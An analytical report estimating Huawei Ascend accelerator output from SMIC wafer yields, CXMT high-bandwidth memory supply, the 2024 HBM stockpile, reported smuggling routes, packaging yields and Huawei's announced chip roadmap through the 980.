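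The first row is hard to believe, because at one good die per wafer SMIC could have made very few 910-series dies. The other three rows are within a factor of two of each other. Another rough check comes from Patel and colleagues, who calculated that Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if memory were unlimited and all of SMIC's advanced capacity went to Ascends. That would take 10 million dies, or 12.5 million with packaging losses, from the 630,000 to 720,000 wafers in their capacity forecast. Each wafer would need to yield 14 to 20 good dies, which is close to the figure from Epoch AI's example.

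The formula is probably too pessimistic about large dies, because defects tend to cluster, ruining a few dies several times over and sparing others. One common correction replaces the exponential with (1 + area × density ÷ 2)^−2. Fitted to the same phone chip yield of 70 per cent, it gives 21 good dies per wafer for the 910C and 58 for the 950. Huawei also sells 950s with some cores switched off, so it can probably use dies in which a defect has spoiled only one core. But the Kirin 9020 predates N+3, and a newer, denser process usually starts with more defects. The 950's package also appears to contain input-output dies, which need their own wafers, perhaps on an older process.

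### Other customers for the wafers

Huawei's phones also use SMIC's advanced output, so not all of it is available for Ascends. Huawei has shipped more than 100 million devices with Kirin chips since 2023, according to Global Times' *Huawei's Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced*. If every chip had the size and yield of Epoch AI's example, one wafer would provide about 320 working chips, and the devices would have used about 310,000 wafers, or 8,000 a month since August 2023. That is two-fifths of the output Nikkei reported for all of China.

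In September 2025 Patel and colleagues wrote that phone chips made better business sense for SMIC than Ascend dies, because small dies have higher yields. The 950 may have changed that. At Epoch AI's assumed price of $20,000 for a 950DT, the 25 accelerators from one wafer would sell for about $500,000, including their memory. For a wafer of phone chips to match that, each chip would have to be worth nearly $1,600, which is more than most phones cost.

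Patel and colleagues also argued that Huawei could make fewer phone chips without harming China's supply, since Chinese phone makers such as Oppo and Xiaomi have theirs made at TSMC. They believe Huawei gets network switches and data-centre processors from TSMC too, which also spares SMIC's capacity. If the US rules of November 2026 further restrict access to TSMC, these chips would compete with Ascends for SMIC's wafers.

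Huawei's rivals in AI chip design also want SMIC's wafers. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, July 2026) described that capacity as a more immediate constraint on China's replacement of Nvidia than the ability to design chips. Cambricon, the best known of these rivals, supplies ByteDance, and Baidu, Alibaba and Biren are also increasing production. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's own factories to free SMIC capacity for such firms, so any delay at those factories would also hurt Huawei's rivals.

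### When logic would limit Ascend output

The argument that logic dies no longer limit Ascend production comes mainly from Patel and colleagues, who calculated in September 2025 that at most 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for millions of dies a month. They probably meant millions a year, because even with perfect yields, 20,000 wafers have room for only 1.6 million 910C dies. They also pointed out that Beijing had asked Washington in trade talks to relax controls on high-bandwidth memory but had not asked for lithography tools or access to TSMC, which it might have requested if wafers were the greater shortage.

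Epoch AI forecasts 1.07 million Ascend 950s for 2026. These need about 2.7 million good dies at an 80 per cent packaging yield, or about 4,400 wafers a month at 50 good dies per wafer. Epoch AI also forecasts 430,000 910Cs. If SMIC had to replace every TSMC die in them, it would need another 6,300 wafers a month at 14 good dies per wafer. The total of 10,700 fits even within Nikkei's capacity figure of just under 20,000 wafers a month, although Huawei's phones would take most of the rest.

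Reports of a wafer shortage don't necessarily contradict this, because a designer such as Biren can be short of wafers while Huawei, which has the largest share of the domestic market, is short of memory. But if Liang and Li are right, Chinese AI chip output as a whole is closer to the wafer limit than Huawei's output alone suggests.

Low yields could make wafers the limit for Huawei too. With 10 good dies per wafer, the lowest case in the table, the 950s alone would need 22,600 wafers a month. A servicing ban could lower yields towards that level, and Ascends would be affected far more than phone chips. If worsening machines doubled the defect density from 0.26 to 0.52 per cm², the yield of Kirin phone chips would fall from 70 to 49 per cent, while the number of good 950 dies per wafer would fall by nearly two-thirds, from 50 to 18.

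Because production takes eight months, SMIC had to start the wafers for accelerators finished in 2026 by April of that year, when it had less capacity than it does now. Wafers made with the capacity that Patel and colleagues expect by the end of 2027 would mostly become accelerators in 2028.

Wafers would also become the limit if memory supply grew much faster than SMIC's output. In a deliberately optimistic scenario for 2030, Epoch AI estimates that Chinese memory would support 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year from Huawei. If those chips needed as much silicon per H100-equivalent as today's Ascends and SMIC's defect density stayed at 0.26, their logic would take 80,000 to 120,000 wafers a month before packaging losses. China aims to produce about that many wafers a month for all its advanced chips within the next two years.

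## High-bandwidth memory and packaging

Analysts expect high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to limit Ascend output in 2026 more than SMIC's wafer supply will. Patel and colleagues thought SMIC could make enough dies for over 5 million 910Cs that year, but expected Chinese-made HBM to be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000. The gap is wide because HBM is difficult to make and a US export control cut off most of the foreign supply at the end of 2024.

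### How memory makers build HBM

An HBM stack is fast because it is wide. It has 1,024 data connections to the processor, while an ordinary memory module has 64. HBM3E, the generation before the newest type, HBM4, sends up to 9.6 billion bits per second through each connection, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*. One stack therefore moves up to

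1,024 × 9.6 billion ÷ 8 = 1.23 trillion bytes per second

or 1.23 TB/s.

The dies in a stack are DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. The memory maker tests every die on the wafer and bonds eight or twelve good ones on top of one another. With dies of 3 GB, an eight-high stack holds 24 GB and a twelve-high stack 36 GB. Heat can crack or warp the thin dies, and one bad joint can spoil the whole stack. If each die bonds correctly with probability p, a stack of n dies works with probability

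stack yield = pⁿ

CXMT (ChangXin Memory Technologies) is China's largest DRAM maker and the country's main hope for domestic HBM. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026), a SemiAnalysis report, estimates that about 70 per cent of CXMT's eight-high stacks survive stacking and bonding. If each layer has the same, independent chance of success, that implies a yield of 95.6 per cent per layer. At that rate, only 59 per cent of twelve-high stacks would survive.

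CXMT loses even more before stacking begins. Wang and colleagues estimate that only 35 per cent of its HBM dies pass the wafer test, because they are larger than ordinary memory dies and must meet stricter requirements. The overall yield is then 0.35 × 0.70, or about 25 per cent.

By Wang and colleagues' figures, raising die yield would increase output more than perfecting stacking, although they call stacking the major obstacle. Raising die yield to the 85 to 90 per cent normal for mature DRAM would increase output by a factor of 2.5, compared with 1.4 for perfect stacking. Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule* likewise described assembling a stack in 2024 as less difficult than fabricating the most advanced DRAM.

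Suppose a wafer holds 500 HBM dies of about 125 mm² each, enough for 62 eight-high stacks. About 15 of those stacks would work at CXMT's estimated yield. About 44 would work at the 70 per cent yield that unnamed sources attribute to SK Hynix, the market leader.

### The December 2024 control and the rush before it

Until 2025 Chinese accelerator makers relied on foreign HBM, most of it from Samsung. On 2 December 2024 the US Commerce Department announced limits on HBM sales to China, and suppliers had to comply fully by 31 December. SemiAnalysis reports differ on whether the limits cover HBM2E. Patel and colleagues wrote that they apply only to memory more advanced than HBM2E, while Wang and colleagues wrote that they apply to HBM2E as well. The stockpile Chinese firms built before the deadline was largely HBM2E. This fits the second account better, because buyers had little reason to hurry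 for a product that would stay legal.

The export control on HBM was expected, because the US government and the press had signalled it for months. Samsung had spare HBM because it had failed to win orders from Western accelerator makers. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung supplied China with 11.4 million stacks, including 7 million in the month between the announcement and the deadline. They put the total from all suppliers and routes at about 13 million stacks.

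### What is left of the stockpile

Epoch AI uses the 13 million stacks to estimate how many 910Cs Huawei can still build in 2026. It assumes that the stacks hold 16 GB each and that 80 per cent of them went to Huawei. It divides the memory in finished accelerators by the packaging yield of 0.8 to account for memory lost in failed packages.

| Step | Calculation | Million GB |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign stacks in China | 13 million × 16 GB | 208.0 |
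| Huawei's share | 208.0 × 0.8 | 166.4 |
| Used for 910Bs, late 2024 and 2025 | 300,000 × 64 GB ÷ 0.8 | −24.0 |
| Used for 910Cs, late 2024 and 2025 | 610,000 × 128 GB ÷ 0.8 | −97.6 |
| Left at the start of 2026 | | 44.8 |

At 128 GB each, 44.8 million GB is enough for 350,000 910Cs, of which 280,000 would survive packaging.

The remainder is a small difference between two large numbers, so modest changes to the assumptions change it substantially. It falls to 215,000 accelerators with a packaging yield of 75 per cent and rises to 410,000 with 90 per cent. Epoch AI is also inconsistent about who owned the stacks. One of its notes attributes all 13 million to Huawei, which would leave enough for 540,000 910Cs.

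Epoch AI's estimate also depends on its starting date, because it subtracts only the accelerators that Huawei made from late 2024 onwards. Patel and colleagues put Huawei's shipments for all of 2024 at 507,000, most of them 910Bs. If some of the accelerators made before late 2024 also used stacks from the 13 million, every 100,000 of them would reduce the number of 910Cs that the remaining stacks could supply by 50,000.

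Epoch AI forecasts that 430,000 910Cs will be built in 2026. Without smuggled memory, the forecast would be 280,000. Epoch AI assumes that memory smuggled in 2025 went into that year's 910Cs, which left enough in the stockpile to build another 150,000 in 2026.

### CXMT and XMC

Once the stockpile is gone, Huawei's legal supply of HBM will come from CXMT and XMC, a much smaller company in Wuhan. CXMT is the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker, with 9 per cent of global revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026). It uses only a small part of its capacity to make HBM.

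The table shows Wang and colleagues' estimates of CXMT's wafer starts and the share of its HBM that Epoch AI assigns to Huawei. The fourth column is calculated from the second, assuming that HBM starts rise in a straight line from one year-end to the next. It applies Epoch AI's five-month lag, so accelerators finished in 2026 use wafers that CXMT started between August 2025 and July 2026.

| Year | HBM wafer starts a month, at year-end | CXMT's total wafer starts a month, at year-end | HBM wafers that reach accelerators during the year | Huawei's assumed share |
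|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5,000 | 265,000 | | |
| 2026 | 30,000 | 350,000 | 110,000 | 75% |
| 2027 | 55,000 | 420,000 | 385,000 | 70% |
| 2028 | 100,000 | 500,000 | 725,000 | 65% |

Huawei's share falls because the rival chip designers that want SMIC's wafers will compete for CXMT's memory too.

CXMT's 110,000 wafers for 2026 provide about 1.7 million stacks at about 15 working stacks per wafer, compared with the roughly 2 million that Patel and colleagues had forecast. The Ascend 950DT uses four stacks, so Huawei's three-quarters share, plus another tenth from XMC, would be enough for about 290,000 chips at an 80 per cent packaging yield. Epoch AI's median estimate is 240,000.

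The lag greatly lowers this result. If CXMT had started 30,000 HBM wafers every month of the year and every stack had gone straight into an accelerator, the same arithmetic would give about 940,000 950DTs. Epoch AI says its two timing assumptions, the lag and the use of year-end rates, cut its 2026 estimate fourfold.

The stockpile is also large compared with CXMT's output. CXMT's 1.7 million stacks of 24 GB hold about 41 million GB, while the 7 million stacks that Samsung shipped in December 2024 held 112 million GB. If yields do not change, CXMT's yearly output would not exceed the whole 208 million GB stockpile until 2028.

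Yields will probably change, and Epoch AI expects them to improve. It estimates that ten times Huawei's domestic HBM supply in 2028 would be worth more than $40 billion at $15 per GB, which implies a domestic supply of about 270 million GB. At a 25 per cent yield, the wafers in the table would give Huawei only about 200 million GB.

XMC's contribution is more uncertain. Epoch AI assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei. A filing reported in OODA Loop's *Chinese firms make headway in producing high bandwidth memory for AI chipsets* (2024) described a planned XMC factory with capacity for 3,000 HBM wafers a month. That is a tenth of CXMT's estimated rate at the end of 2026, but a plan from 2024 is weak evidence of output in 2026.

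Huawei's product listings are consistent with a supply of eight-high stacks. The 96 GB version of the 950DT uses four eight-high stacks, and the 144 GB version uses four twelve-high stacks. Huawei lists 4 TB/s of bandwidth for both, so the smaller version does not appear to be a 144 GB chip with one faulty stack, a possibility Epoch AI considered. Losing a stack would leave 108 GB and cut the bandwidth to 3 TB/s. In June 2026, Wang and colleagues believed that CXMT was still struggling to supply eight-high HBM3 reliably and was having even more trouble with twelve-high stacks.

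The United States also controls exports of some tools for making HBM, though less completely than lithography tools. According to Epoch AI, the controls cover the machines that fill the memory dies' vertical channels with metal. They also restrict sales of the machines that etch those channels by the American supplier Lam Research, but not by Japan's Tokyo Electron. Most bonding, dicing and alignment tools are not controlled. Patel and colleagues write that CXMT stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024 and can use older bonding machines, which are slower but not much more expensive to run. Chinese toolmakers, including Naura, are developing their own equipment for assembling HBM stacks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production*.

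CXMT has a commercial reason to move to HBM slowly, because each wafer it switches from ordinary DRAM lowers its profit. Ordinary DRAM gives more than three times as many bits per wafer as HBM, and a worldwide shortage has made it extremely profitable. CXMT's gross margin reached 89.5 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Standard's *China's CXMT reports quarterly profit after Asia's biggest IPO this year* (2026). Wang and colleagues assume that government pressure will outweigh this incentive, since Beijing wants domestic AI chips. Without that pressure, their figures for 2027 and 2028 would be too high.

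### CXMT's HBM in late 2026

CXMT itself has said almost nothing publicly about HBM. Its share prospectus doesn't mention HBM and assigns all the planned proceeds to DRAM production lines and research. Its half-year report of 29 August lists DDR5 and LPDDR products but gives no HBM specifications, stack heights, output or yields, according to UDN's *長鑫HBM3E開始小量生產 阿里、寒武紀展開測試！最快明年採用*.

At its late-October results briefing, CXMT discussed its fifth-generation DRAM process and a new memory-cell design. Its president, Cao Kanyu, said customers had already booked the 2027 capacity for DDR5 and similar products (UDN's *長鑫：DDR6 打入創新應用 4F²前瞻技術不會在短期全部轉化利潤* (2026)). Those orders compete with HBM for wafers. At a second briefing on 17 November, he mentioned long-term supply agreements with several large customers, according to Global Times (2026), which reported no comments from him on HBM.

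CXMT's revenue figures put an upper limit on its HBM sales. DDR products brought in 46.22 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 and LPDDR products 52.02 per cent, according to ITHome's *长鑫科技：2026 年 LPDDR 系列产品实现 781.91 亿元收入，占营业收入比例 52.02%* (2026). That leaves 1.76 per cent, about 2.6 billion yuan or $400 million, for everything else. If all of it were HBM at $15 per GB, CXMT would have sold about 26 million GB in six months. The 240,000 950DTs in Epoch AI's forecast need about 29 million GB over the whole year. The revenue split therefore doesn't rule out the forecast, but the forecast would be hard to meet if an ordinary amount of the remaining revenue came from products other than HBM.

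The same figures make a more optimistic report hard to believe. Newsquawk's *China's CXMT plans to mass-produce 12-high HBM next year*, citing the Korean outlet ET News, said CXMT was converting about 20 per cent of its DRAM output to HBM. That would be about 70,000 wafers a month, more than twice Wang and colleagues' estimate for the end of 2026.

More direct evidence comes from two unnamed people who told Reuters in late October that CXMT had sent HBM3E samples to several Chinese chip designers. One of them expected limited production to begin within two months. They put the yield at 20 to 30 per cent, which agrees with Wang and colleagues' estimate of 25 per cent for the older HBM3. One of them said that the memory performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than its HBM3E (The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*). The Information reported that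 CXMT was already making small quantities and planned to expand production in 2027, and that Cambricon and Alibaba's chip unit T-Head were testing the memory (relayed in The Standard's *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports*).

This HBM3E can have contributed little to 2026 production, because CXMT would have had to start the wafers by July. Epoch AI's forecast for the 950DT therefore holds only if CXMT made HBM3-class memory in volume in the first half of the year, and there is little public sign that it did. Korean industry sources quoted in Wccftech's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* said that CXMT's HBM3 was still in testing and unlikely to reach mass production in 2026. CXMT may have supplied Huawei quietly, but 240,000 looks more like a high estimate than a middle one.

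Earlier reports about CXMT were also too optimistic. In October 2025 DIGITIMES described HBM3 samples for Huawei as a prelude to large-scale manufacturing in 2026, and noted claims that CXMT's yield was only slightly below Samsung's. In November 2026 Laila Khawaja of the research firm Gavekal Technologies told The Korea Times that CXMT "is not yet capable of mass-producing HBM profitably". Because CXMT is state-backed, it can produce HBM at a loss, but it will probably produce less than it would if HBM were profitable.

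### Huawei's own memory designs

Huawei has announced two memory designs of its own for the 950 series, HiBL 1.0 for the 950PR and HiZQ 2.0 for the 950DT. It still needs a DRAM maker to supply the dies, so these designs don't free it from the shortage, but a custom design can be faster than the industry standard. Each of the 950DT's four stacks provides 1 TB/s, compared with about 0.82 TB/s for standard HBM3. Wang and colleagues expect custom memory from Huawei and CXMT to close the bandwidth gap with foreign suppliers. If CXMT's stacks only match standard HBM3, a 950DT would get about 3.3 TB/s instead of 4 TB/s.

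HiBL, the memory in the 950PR, may not be conventional HBM. Epoch AI infers that it resembles LPDDR, the low-power memory used in phones. The timing supports this, because the 950PR went into volume production in early 2026, when CXMT made very little HBM but a lot of LPDDR. Epoch AI also thinks CXMT may have designed a custom memory for Huawei, somewhere between the two types.

If the inference is right, the memory for the 950PR uses little of CXMT's capacity. The 750,000 units in Epoch AI's forecast would contain 96 million GB. This estimate assumes that a wafer of ordinary DRAM provides about 1,100 GB, three times as much as an HBM wafer at a 25 per cent yield. The units would then need about 87,000 wafers, or between 2 and 3 per cent of what CXMT can process in a year. Huawei could probably make many more 950PRs before it ran out of this memory.

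The 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C. Patel and colleagues consider such memory unsuitable for leading language models trained with current reinforcement-learning methods, because that training generates large amounts of text, which depends on fast memory. Nvidia sells the RTX Pro 6000, which has the same bandwidth and similar arithmetic speed, so the design has other uses.

### Smuggled memory

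Wang and colleagues report that some Chinese companies still obtain HBM3 from foreign makers through offices or partner companies in third countries. In another method, a packaging firm abroad mounts the memory on a partly assembled module that export rules don't treat as a finished AI chip. A Chinese firm then imports the module, removes the HBM and repackages it with a domestic processor.

Patel and colleagues alleged that CoAsia Electronics and Faraday supplied China with HBM attached to non-functional chips. Because the companies' revenues had returned to normal, Patel and colleagues believed in September 2025 that the trade had stopped after they reported it. The allegations are unproven.

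Epoch AI uses the two companies' monthly revenue reports to estimate how much HBM reached China. It treats revenue above a normal baseline as sales of smuggled HBM, divides it by an assumed price of $15 per GB, and assumes Huawei received 80 per cent of the memory. For 2026, this gives enough memory for 80,000 950DTs. Working backwards, 80,000 chips with 96 GB each need 9.6 million GB, allowing for packaging losses, so the total flow would be 12 million GB and the excess revenue about $180 million. The same calculation gives excess revenue of about $450 million for the 150,000 extra 910Cs from the 2025 flow.

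Epoch AI calls the method highly speculative and its result a scenario, not a point estimate. One weakness is that ordinary memory prices rose steeply in the same period. CXMT's average price rose by 63, 68 and 57 per cent in three successive quarters up to early 2026, so it more than quadrupled, and foreign makers charged slightly more than CXMT. A distributor of Samsung memory could therefore have reported several times its earlier revenue without selling any HBM.

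The assumed price may also be too low. The people who spoke to Reuters said HBM can cost several times the normal price through unofficial channels. At $45 per GB, the same $180 million would buy enough memory for about 27,000 950DTs instead of 80,000. But the revenue figures cover only two companies and exclude anything others smuggle, so the true flow could also be larger.

### Packaging capacity and yield

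Epoch AI considers packaging a Chinese strength, because companies such as JCET, Tongfu Microelectronics and Huatian have assembled chips for foreign customers for decades. Tongfu also helped CXMT make its first HBM samples. CXMT planned to open its own HBM packaging plant in Shanghai at the end of 2026, according to UDN's *長鑫高頻寬記憶體 2026年量產*.

Packaging yield matters most when memory is scarce. To finish 320,000 Ascend 950DTs at an 80 per cent yield, Huawei must assemble 400,000. The 80,000 failures waste 320,000 HBM stacks, about as many as CXMT gets from 21,000 wafers. Raising the yield to 90 per cent would give Huawei 12.5 per cent more accelerators from the same memory.

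There are far fewer public estimates of packaging capacity than of wafer capacity, and Epoch AI's model includes none. Interposers shouldn't require many wafers. Epoch AI's forecast for 2026 includes about 750,000 accelerators with HBM, or 940,000 before packaging losses. If each needed a 1,500 mm² interposer (an assumption), about 30 would fit on a wafer, and the year's production would take about 31,000 wafers. SMIC processes many times that many each month, and interposers don't need its advanced lines. The capacity of the machines that bond the parts together is harder to judge.

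Prices and production decisions suggest that packaging was not the tightest limit in 2026. Chinese designers paid several times the normal price for HBM, which would make little sense if they had no spare packaging capacity to use it. CXMT is also starting HBM3E production even though it expects to discard or rework most of its output. In September Reuters reported that Huawei, Cambricon and two smaller rivals had raised their chip prices by 20 to 50 per cent as memory costs made it harder for them to increase production.

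Packaging is more likely to become the limit in 2027 or 2028. By Wang and colleagues' figures, the number of HBM wafers reaching accelerators each year will grow more than sixfold between 2026 and 2028, and assembly firms will have to expand both stacking and final packaging to use them. Huawei also plans to put more silicon and memory into each package, which creates more ways for an assembly to fail and makes each failure more expensive. Analysts quoted by Global Times in November already listed advanced packaging alongside HBM as a constraint on output and delivery times.

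## Huawei's announced chip roadmap

In September 2025, Eric Xu presented a detailed plan for three future generations of Ascend chips at Huawei Connect, the company's annual conference in Shanghai. At the next conference, on 17 September 2026, rotating chairman David Wang moved up the release of the second generation and added a fourth. Huawei plans to roughly double the rated speed per chip with each generation. The roadmap gives no production targets, so its effect on training compute depends on how much silicon and memory each faster chip needs.

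### The 2025 roadmap and its 2026 revision

Xu said that Huawei would release a new generation every year and "double compute with each release". The 960 would have twice the speed, memory and memory bandwidth of the 950. The 970 would double the speed again, though Huawei was still settling some of the 970's specifications.

Wang split the 960 into two chips, as Huawei had done with the 950. According to *Advancing the Agentic World, Building a Solid Silicon Foundation* (2026), Huawei's account of his speech, the 960DT will arrive three quarters ahead of schedule and the 960PR one quarter ahead. The 970 is still planned for the same year, but Huawei no longer specifies a quarter. The table's dates come from Huawei's two announcements, and its specifications come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap*.

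| Chip | Date given in 2025 | Date given in 2026 | FP8 / FP4 (PFLOPS) | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Q1 2026 | – | 1 / 2 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | Shipped, in volume production since early 2026 |
| 950DT | Q4 2026 | – | 1 / 2 | 144 GB | 4.0 TB/s | On sale, mostly with 96 GB; volume unconfirmed |
| 960DT | Q4 2027 | Q1 2027 | 2 / 4 | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s | Announced |
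| 960PR | Q4 2027 | Q3 2027 | 2 / 8 | 192 GB | 2.4 TB/s | Announced |
| 970 | Q4 2028 | 2028 | 3.6 / 14 | 288 GB | 14.4 TB/s | Announced |
| 980 | – | 2029 | 7.2 / 28 | 384 GB | 38.4 TB/s | Announced, preliminary figures |

Huawei cut the 970's specified FP8 speed from 4 to 3.6 PFLOPS, so it is no longer quite double the 960's, and raised its FP4 speed from 8 to 14 PFLOPS. The 960PR, 970 and 980 are about four times as fast in FP4 as in FP8, while earlier chips were twice as fast, so Huawei has apparently redesigned its low-precision circuits. Tom's Hardware treats FP8 as the training figure and FP4 as the inference figure, which would make the revised 970 much better at inference and slightly worse at training.

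Xu had also said that every new chip would have more memory than the one before, but the 970 now has the same 288 GB as the 960DT, perhaps because Huawei expects memory to remain scarce.

### What Huawei has delivered

The 950PR arrived on time, but it is harder to judge whether the 950DT did. In June 2026 Huawei vice president Chen Lin said the 950DT would reach Huawei's cloud service later in the year, according to TechRadar's *Huawei just dropped a major AI chip surprise* (2026). By September Huawei was claiming "large-scale commercial use" for the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, a large system built from 950DTs, before the quarter in which Xu had promised the system.

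Tom's Hardware could not tell which systems Huawei meant. The system Huawei exhibited in July had 1,024 accelerators, an eighth of the announced maximum, and the company's website did not list the full version. Huawei also said the 950DT had done well in tests and it expected many Chinese developers to begin training models on it in 2027. Supply is so tight that Huawei recently raised the 950DT's price by 60 per cent, according to *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times.

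A date on the roadmap therefore marks a chip's first availability, and large training runs on it come later. The new date for the 960DT is credible as a date of first availability. If SMIC and its partners need eight months to turn a wafer into a packaged Ascend, as JP Morgan estimates, chips that go on sale by the end of March 2027 come from wafers that SMIC started by July 2026. Huawei would have committed those wafers before Wang spoke and would already have some idea of how they were turning out. It is less clear how many 960DTs will follow, because Wang did not explain how Huawei would overcome its manufacturing bottlenecks.

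### Where each doubling comes from

A chip designer can fit more computing power into a package by making transistors denser, making each die larger or using more dies. These gains multiply, so a chip with 20 per cent more density and twice the silicon area has 2.4 times as many transistors.

Huawei can gain little from higher transistor density. Epoch AI expects the 960 to use the same SMIC N+3 process as the 950, so none of the first doubling would come from the process. The 970 will probably move to N+4, it thinks, but that is only about 20 per cent denser. Epoch AI therefore describes Huawei's near-term plan as largely a packaging roadmap.

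The table shows how much silicon the roadmap would need if speed rose only with the number of transistors. It starts from the 950's 800 mm² of logic and assumes the 980 stays on N+4.

| Chip | FP8 speed against the 950 | Process | Logic area needed | Number of 400 mm² dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950 | 1× | N+3 | 800 mm² | 2 |
| 960 | 2× | N+3 | 1,600 mm² | 4 |
| 970 | 3.6× | N+4 | 2,400 mm² | 6 |
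| 980 | 7.2× | N+4 | 4,800 mm² | 12 |

Better circuit designs or higher clock speeds would reduce the areas in the table, but the 980 still looks much more ambitious than the 960. The 960 needs only about 20 per cent more logic than the 910C, which Huawei already makes with two dies of 665 mm². The 980 would need as much logic as five or six dies of the maximum size, about 850 mm² each. TSMC's largest packages in 2026 have room for 5.5 times that maximum area, and the memory must fit in the same space. Chinese packaging firms would have to exceed that by 2029, unless Huawei gets much of the 980's speed from something other than more logic area.

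Huawei can get the extra area by using bigger dies or more dies, but bigger dies are very expensive at SMIC's yields. At Epoch AI's defect density, a wafer with room for about 64 dies of 800 mm² would produce only 8 working dies, enough for four 960s. The same wafer would produce about 50 working 400 mm² dies, enough for twelve.

Using more dies moves the risk to packaging. A 910C joins two logic dies to eight memory stacks, and Epoch AI assumes that 80 per cent of these packages work. If every part is equally likely to spoil the package and later chips also use eight stacks, the yield would fall to 77 per cent for a 960 with four logic dies, 73 per cent for a 970 with six and 64 per cent for a 980 with twelve. Experience may improve these yields, but Huawei plans to change the package every year, which leaves little time to learn.

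### Compute per gigabyte of memory

If HBM limits production, the combined speed of the accelerators that Huawei can make is

total speed = memory supply × (speed per accelerator ÷ memory per accelerator)

With a fixed supply of HBM, a faster chip adds to total compute only if its speed grows by a larger percentage than its memory. The next table applies the announced specifications to 100 million GB of working HBM, before packaging losses.

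| Accelerator | FP8 speed per GB (TFLOPS) | Accelerators from 100 million GB | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950DT, 96 GB | 10.4 | 1,040,000 | 530,000 |
| 950DT, 144 GB | 6.9 | 690,000 | 350,000 |
| 960DT, 288 GB | 6.9 | 350,000 | 350,000 |
| 970, 288 GB | 12.5 | 350,000 | 630,000 |
| 980, 384 GB | 18.8 | 260,000 | 950,000 |

On paper, a 960DT has the speed and memory of two 144 GB 950DTs, so it uses the same amount of memory per unit of speed and, if the calculation above is right, the same amount of SMIC's silicon. Bringing its release forward by three quarters therefore adds nothing to total computing power when memory is the limit. It could even reduce the total, because the 950DTs that Huawei currently lists have 96 GB. Replacing them with 288 GB 960DTs would cut the computing power from a given supply of memory by a third, or by about a quarter if the 96 GB chips run at their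 listed 919 TFLOPS and the 960DT reaches its full 2 PFLOPS.

The 960DT still has advantages for training. A run needs half as many 960DTs as 950DTs to reach the same rated speed, which reduces communication between chips, and each 960DT has 2.4 times the memory bandwidth.

This result depends on the 960DT's final memory capacity. The evidence for 288 GB is fairly consistent. Xu promised twice the memory of the 950, and the large system he announced for the 960 had 4,460 TB for 15,488 chips, or 288 GB each. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), which draws on The Register, gives the same figure for the 960DT.

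In 2026 Huawei described a smaller system, the Atlas 960E, with 4,096 chips and up to 1 petabyte of HBM. That is about 244 GB per chip, less than the expected 288 GB. Huawei may have rounded down, since 288 GB per chip would total 1.18 petabytes. But the 950DTs it lists have a third less memory than it announced. A 960DT cut by the same proportion would have 192 GB and provide 10.4 TFLOPS per GB, the same as the 96 GB 950DT, so its early arrival would neither raise nor lower total compute.

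The published specifications do not give the number of memory stacks in the 960DT, which determines how fast each stack must be. Eight stacks of 36 GB would each have to deliver 1.2 TB/s, about the speed of HBM3E, which CXMT was only sampling in October 2026. Twelve stacks of 24 GB would need only 0.8 TB/s each, about the speed of ordinary HBM3, and could be eight-high stacks, which are easier for CXMT to make, but the package would have to hold four more stacks, each of which could fail. Either way, memory for chips finished by March 2027 must come from wafers started by about October 2026, so the first 960DTs will probably be few or will use foreign memory.

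The 970 is the first chip on the roadmap that would clearly get more compute out of scarce memory. It provides 80 per cent more FP8 speed than the 960DT from the same 288 GB. Its memory bandwidth is 4 TB/s for each PFLOPS, the same as the 950DT's, so bandwidth need not limit its speed any more than it does the 950DT's. But that bandwidth requires better memory than China makes now. From the 970's total of 14.4 TB/s, Epoch AI infers that Huawei expects its suppliers to reach a level between HBM3E and HBM4 by the end of 2028.

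If memory limits Huawei's production, the company could probably get enough logic dies for the 350,000 970s in the table. At six dies per chip and 50 good dies per wafer, these would take about 3,500 wafers a month for a year. That is far below even the lowest estimate of China's current advanced output, just under 20,000 wafers a month.

Huawei's new date for the 970 doesn't specify a quarter, and the timing affects how much computing power it can produce in 2028. Epoch AI treats the 960 as Huawei's main chip for 2028 because Xu had scheduled the 970 for the end of that year. If Huawei keeps to that schedule, the 970 will add almost nothing to 2028 production. If Huawei brings it forward to the start of the year, as it did with the 960DT, it could produce up to 80 per cent more computing power in 2028 with the same amount of memory.

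Nvidia's compute per gigabyte of memory is also rising. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips will provide 2.7 times as much compute per gigabyte as Huawei's in 2026 and about 9 times as much in 2028, when Nvidia may cut the memory on its top chip because of the same worldwide shortage. If Huawei could switch completely from the 960DT to the 970 by then, the ratio would fall to about 5.

### LogicFolding and the Tau Scaling Law

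LogicFolding is Huawei's method of stacking logic dies and dividing circuits between the layers. The solder bumps that connect the layers of an HBM stack are too large and too far apart for logic, whose layers must exchange far more signals. LogicFolding instead uses hybrid bonding, which joins the copper pads of two dies directly. A signal that would otherwise cross the die can take a much shorter path to the layer above. Shorter paths allow higher clock speeds and require fewer buffers, the circuits that strengthen signals along long wires.

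Stacking could also increase memory bandwidth. Memory connections currently run along the edges of a logic die. Doubling a die's width and height quadruples its area but only doubles the length of its edges, so the number of arithmetic units grows faster than the number of memory connections. Memory bonded directly above or below the logic could connect across the whole surface. This would be a further step beyond stacking logic on logic, which adds arithmetic units without adding any edge.

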